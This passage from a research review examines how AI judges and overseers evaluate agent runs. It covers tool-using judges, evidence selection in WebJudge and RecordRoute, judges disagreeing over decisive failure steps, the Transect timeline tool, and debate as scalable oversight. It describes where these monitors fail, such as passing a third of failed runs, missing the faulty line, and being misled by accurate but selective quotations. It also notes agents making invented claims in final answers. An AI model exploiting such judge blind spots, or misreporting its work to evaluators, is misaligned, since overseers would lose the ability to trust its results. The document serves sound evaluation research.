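| DeepSeek V3.2, with tools | 77.3 | 34% | 15% |

F1 makes the judges look better than they are. The published error rates imply that a judge passing everything would score about 67, more than either model scored by reading alone. Balanced accuracy shows the gain more clearly, rising from about 61% to 73% for GPT-5 mini and from 65% to 75% for DeepSeek.

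DeepSeek mostly used its tools to confirm good work. With them, it rejected less than half as much successful work as it did without them, but it still passed about a third of the failures. On file-organising tasks, it passed 49% of failures with tools and 50% without. A developer who wants a judge to catch faults therefore benefits less from the tools than the F1 scores suggest.

A stronger model can also make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 by reading alone, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools. In a smaller test of four other models on three kinds of task, tools helped in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. These models date from 2025 or early 2026, and current ones may use tools better.

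Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's remaining errors by cause. Failing to call a needed tool usually caused 12% of them or less, though it caused 27% in one group. Far more often, the judge misread what a tool returned, or read it correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, an agent had to move all duplicate files into a folder but left one copy of each behind. The judge confirmed this, considered the correct reading of the instruction, and then accepted the agent's reading as defensible.

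These categories probably understate how often a judge fails to look in the right place. In another case, an agent had to fix a bug in a program and changed the wrong line. The judge opened the file but spent most of its effort on the agent's change and never checked the line that contained the bug. Shi and colleagues count this as misreading a tool's output, but the judge also failed to look in the right place.

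### Choosing the evidence for the judge

Another design first selects the important parts of a run and gives the judge only those. WebJudge, introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*, does this for web agents. A model lists the requirements stated in the task, then scores every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance. The judge gets the requirements, the agent's actions and the highest-scoring screenshots.

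With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with human raters on 85.7% of runs. A judge given only the final screenshot agreed on 79.5%, and WebVoyager's judge, which received all the screenshots, agreed on 78.7%. A judge that rejected every run would have agreed on about 61%, because the agents usually failed. WebJudge's agreement also declined less on long runs, including some of 80 steps.

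Selection may not fully explain the result. WebVoyager's judge also read the agent's final answer, which sometimes contained invented claims, and it didn't get the list of actions. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a similar method with a newer model, Qwen 3.5 27B, and found almost the same agreement, 129 of 150 runs.

According to *FocusMem* (2026), the official version of WebJudge keeps at most fifty screenshots and doesn't read the agent's final answer. It therefore can't catch an agent that opens the right page and then tells the user the wrong price. WebJudge also chooses screenshots based on what the task states. If the task is to order ingredients for a quick noodle sauce, a screenshot with an allergy warning may get a low score because the task doesn't mention allergies.

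For text records, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on labelled failures to pick the step where a run went wrong. A second program then named the type of error from the text of that step alone. Together, the two programs got the agent, step and type of error all correct in 77.5% of cases. When the second program read the whole run instead, with the choice of step unchanged, the figure fell to 69.3%. The selected step contained about a fifth of the text in a typical run.

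The second program is a simple classifier based on words and word fragments, so it can easily confuse an error with its consequences. Reading everything might hurt a capable language model less.

Picking the right step is harder. RecordRoute picked it in 90.9% of runs with planted faults, but in only 27.1% and 37.5% of runs in two collections of natural failures. On the planted faults, it still scored 86.8% after the researchers hid the words that carried the content, which suggests that planting a fault leaves traces in the text's form. On the second collection of natural failures (126 runs), three older open language models found the step only 8% to 20% of the time, but they had not been trained on labelled failures.

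Duan and colleagues also tried an ordinary keyword search that ranked steps by how well they matched the task. On those 126 runs, it ranked the faulty step first 12.7% of the time, about the same as random choice. But the faulty step was among its top three results 65.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for random choice and 77.8% for RecordRoute. A search may therefore be more useful for giving a judge several steps to read than for choosing one.

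### Disagreement about the decisive step

Selecting the decisive step also assumes that judges can agree on what it is. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the three main judges, OpenAI models from different generations, gave the same answer on only 3 of 57 programming runs. They disagreed partly about whether there had been a mistake at all. In the 47 failed runs, GPT-6.1 Sol almost always named a mistake, while o3 found none in 13.

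The researchers then checked the judges' answers by restarting the agent many times from just before a step and from just after it, and comparing how often it went on to succeed. If the step had doomed the run, the agent should have succeeded less often when restarted after it. But for 64 of the 95 judge-named steps they tested, the agent succeeded at least as often after the step as before it. Of the judges' 188 answers on failed runs, only 7 named the step with the largest drop in success rate.

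Some of these steps may have done slight harm that the test missed, since 16 restarts on each side could easily fail to detect a drop of 10 percentage points. A step can also be a mistake without affecting the outcome, if the agent would normally recover from it. But a developer deciding where to intervene needs to know which step ruined the agent's chance of success. Restarting at the steps the judges named didn't help, whereas restarting at the point the measurements indicated raised expected success from 44% to 57%.

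Human judgment wasn't clearly better. A software engineer labelled some of the same runs, and 5 of the 10 steps tested from those labels also showed no drop. The measurements took an average of 331 restarts per run, which is far too many for routine use.

### A timeline with links to the transcript

If nobody can reliably pick the decisive step, a tool could instead help people navigate the whole run. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The tool places recorded events, such as the launch of a subagent or a message from an operator, on a timeline of the agent's turns. Language models label what the agent was doing at each turn, using categories the evaluator defines. The evaluator can go from any label or event to its source in the transcript.

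In one example, an agent tried to write a machine learning paper. The agent and its 79 subagents produced almost 13 million tokens. The timeline shows a long early stretch of sorting out permissions and tools, and a late stretch of writing and reviewing. Only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses.

Pilditch and colleagues caution that the last number may understate how often the agent formed hypotheses. Each output got only one main label, so the labeller may have missed hypotheses that came up during other work. They call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

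They also warn that language models give evaluators a lot of freedom in how they analyse a transcript. An evaluator chooses the model, the categories, the amount of text behind each label and the statistics, and each choice can affect the result. Suppose there are three reasonable models, three sets of categories and two ways to divide the transcript. That makes 18 possible analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a pattern that isn't there, the chance that at least one would do so is

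$$1-0.95^{18}\approx 0.60$$

Analyses of the same transcript aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. But an evaluator who tries several analyses and reports the most interesting one can still mislead people without meaning to. Transect stores the settings, prompts and answers behind each label so that others can check them. It can also label a transcript several times. In the example, the same model labelled each output five times and gave 82% of them the same research label every time. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but Pilditch and colleagues had no expert labels to check their accuracy against.

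Gaps in the record also leave gaps in the timeline. Transect found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, but the purpose was unclear in 558 of them. It missed other exchanges because it didn't process some shell commands and direct messages. Opening a file also doesn't show that an agent used what was in it, so an evaluator still has to read the later edits.

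### Letting two opponents choose the quotations

A judge who doesn't know what to look for could rely on someone who has read the whole record and has a reason to find the problem. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides between them. If one model defends the peanut sauce, the other can strengthen its case by quoting turn 2, so the judge doesn't need to think of allergies first.

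*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debate on questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The debaters could argue freely and reveal passages from the text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. The stories were about 7,000 tokens long, and each debate was limited to 900 words. Software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly. For comparison, some judges got no help, and others questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

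| What the judge had | Language model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A language model judge that read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap. These tests used GPT-4 Turbo as the debater, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Much of the judges' accuracy came from the quotations. In a separate test, judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. When human judges of a debate got the answer wrong, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually because it had chosen poor quotations and left out evidence that was in the story.

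A single adviser can obscure the relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this caused many errors in the earlier human experiments. Khan and colleagues also found that judges did worse as a single adviser became more persuasive, but better as debaters became more persuasive.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with other texts and models. Judges again did better with a debate than with no text, except for the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it read the text itself. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Debate with quotations is therefore most useful when the judge can't read the record, perhaps because it is too long or confidential.

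More recent studies mostly don't hide a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer but is less capable than the models it judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason for caution about replacing human judges with small models.

Checking that a quotation is exact doesn't show that it is fair. Suppose the user mentioned a nut allergy in turn 2 and said in turn 8 that a new test had ruled it out. A debater could quote turn 2 accurately and still mislead the judge, unless the opponent found turn 8. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that accurate individual reports can still add up to a strategically chosen reading of the evidence.

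Debaters also can't quote information that isn't in the log. If the agent ordered a noodle kit and the peanuts are listed only on the grocer's page, neither debater will find them. A judge with a browser could, but only if it checks the ingredients and the page hasn't changed since the order.
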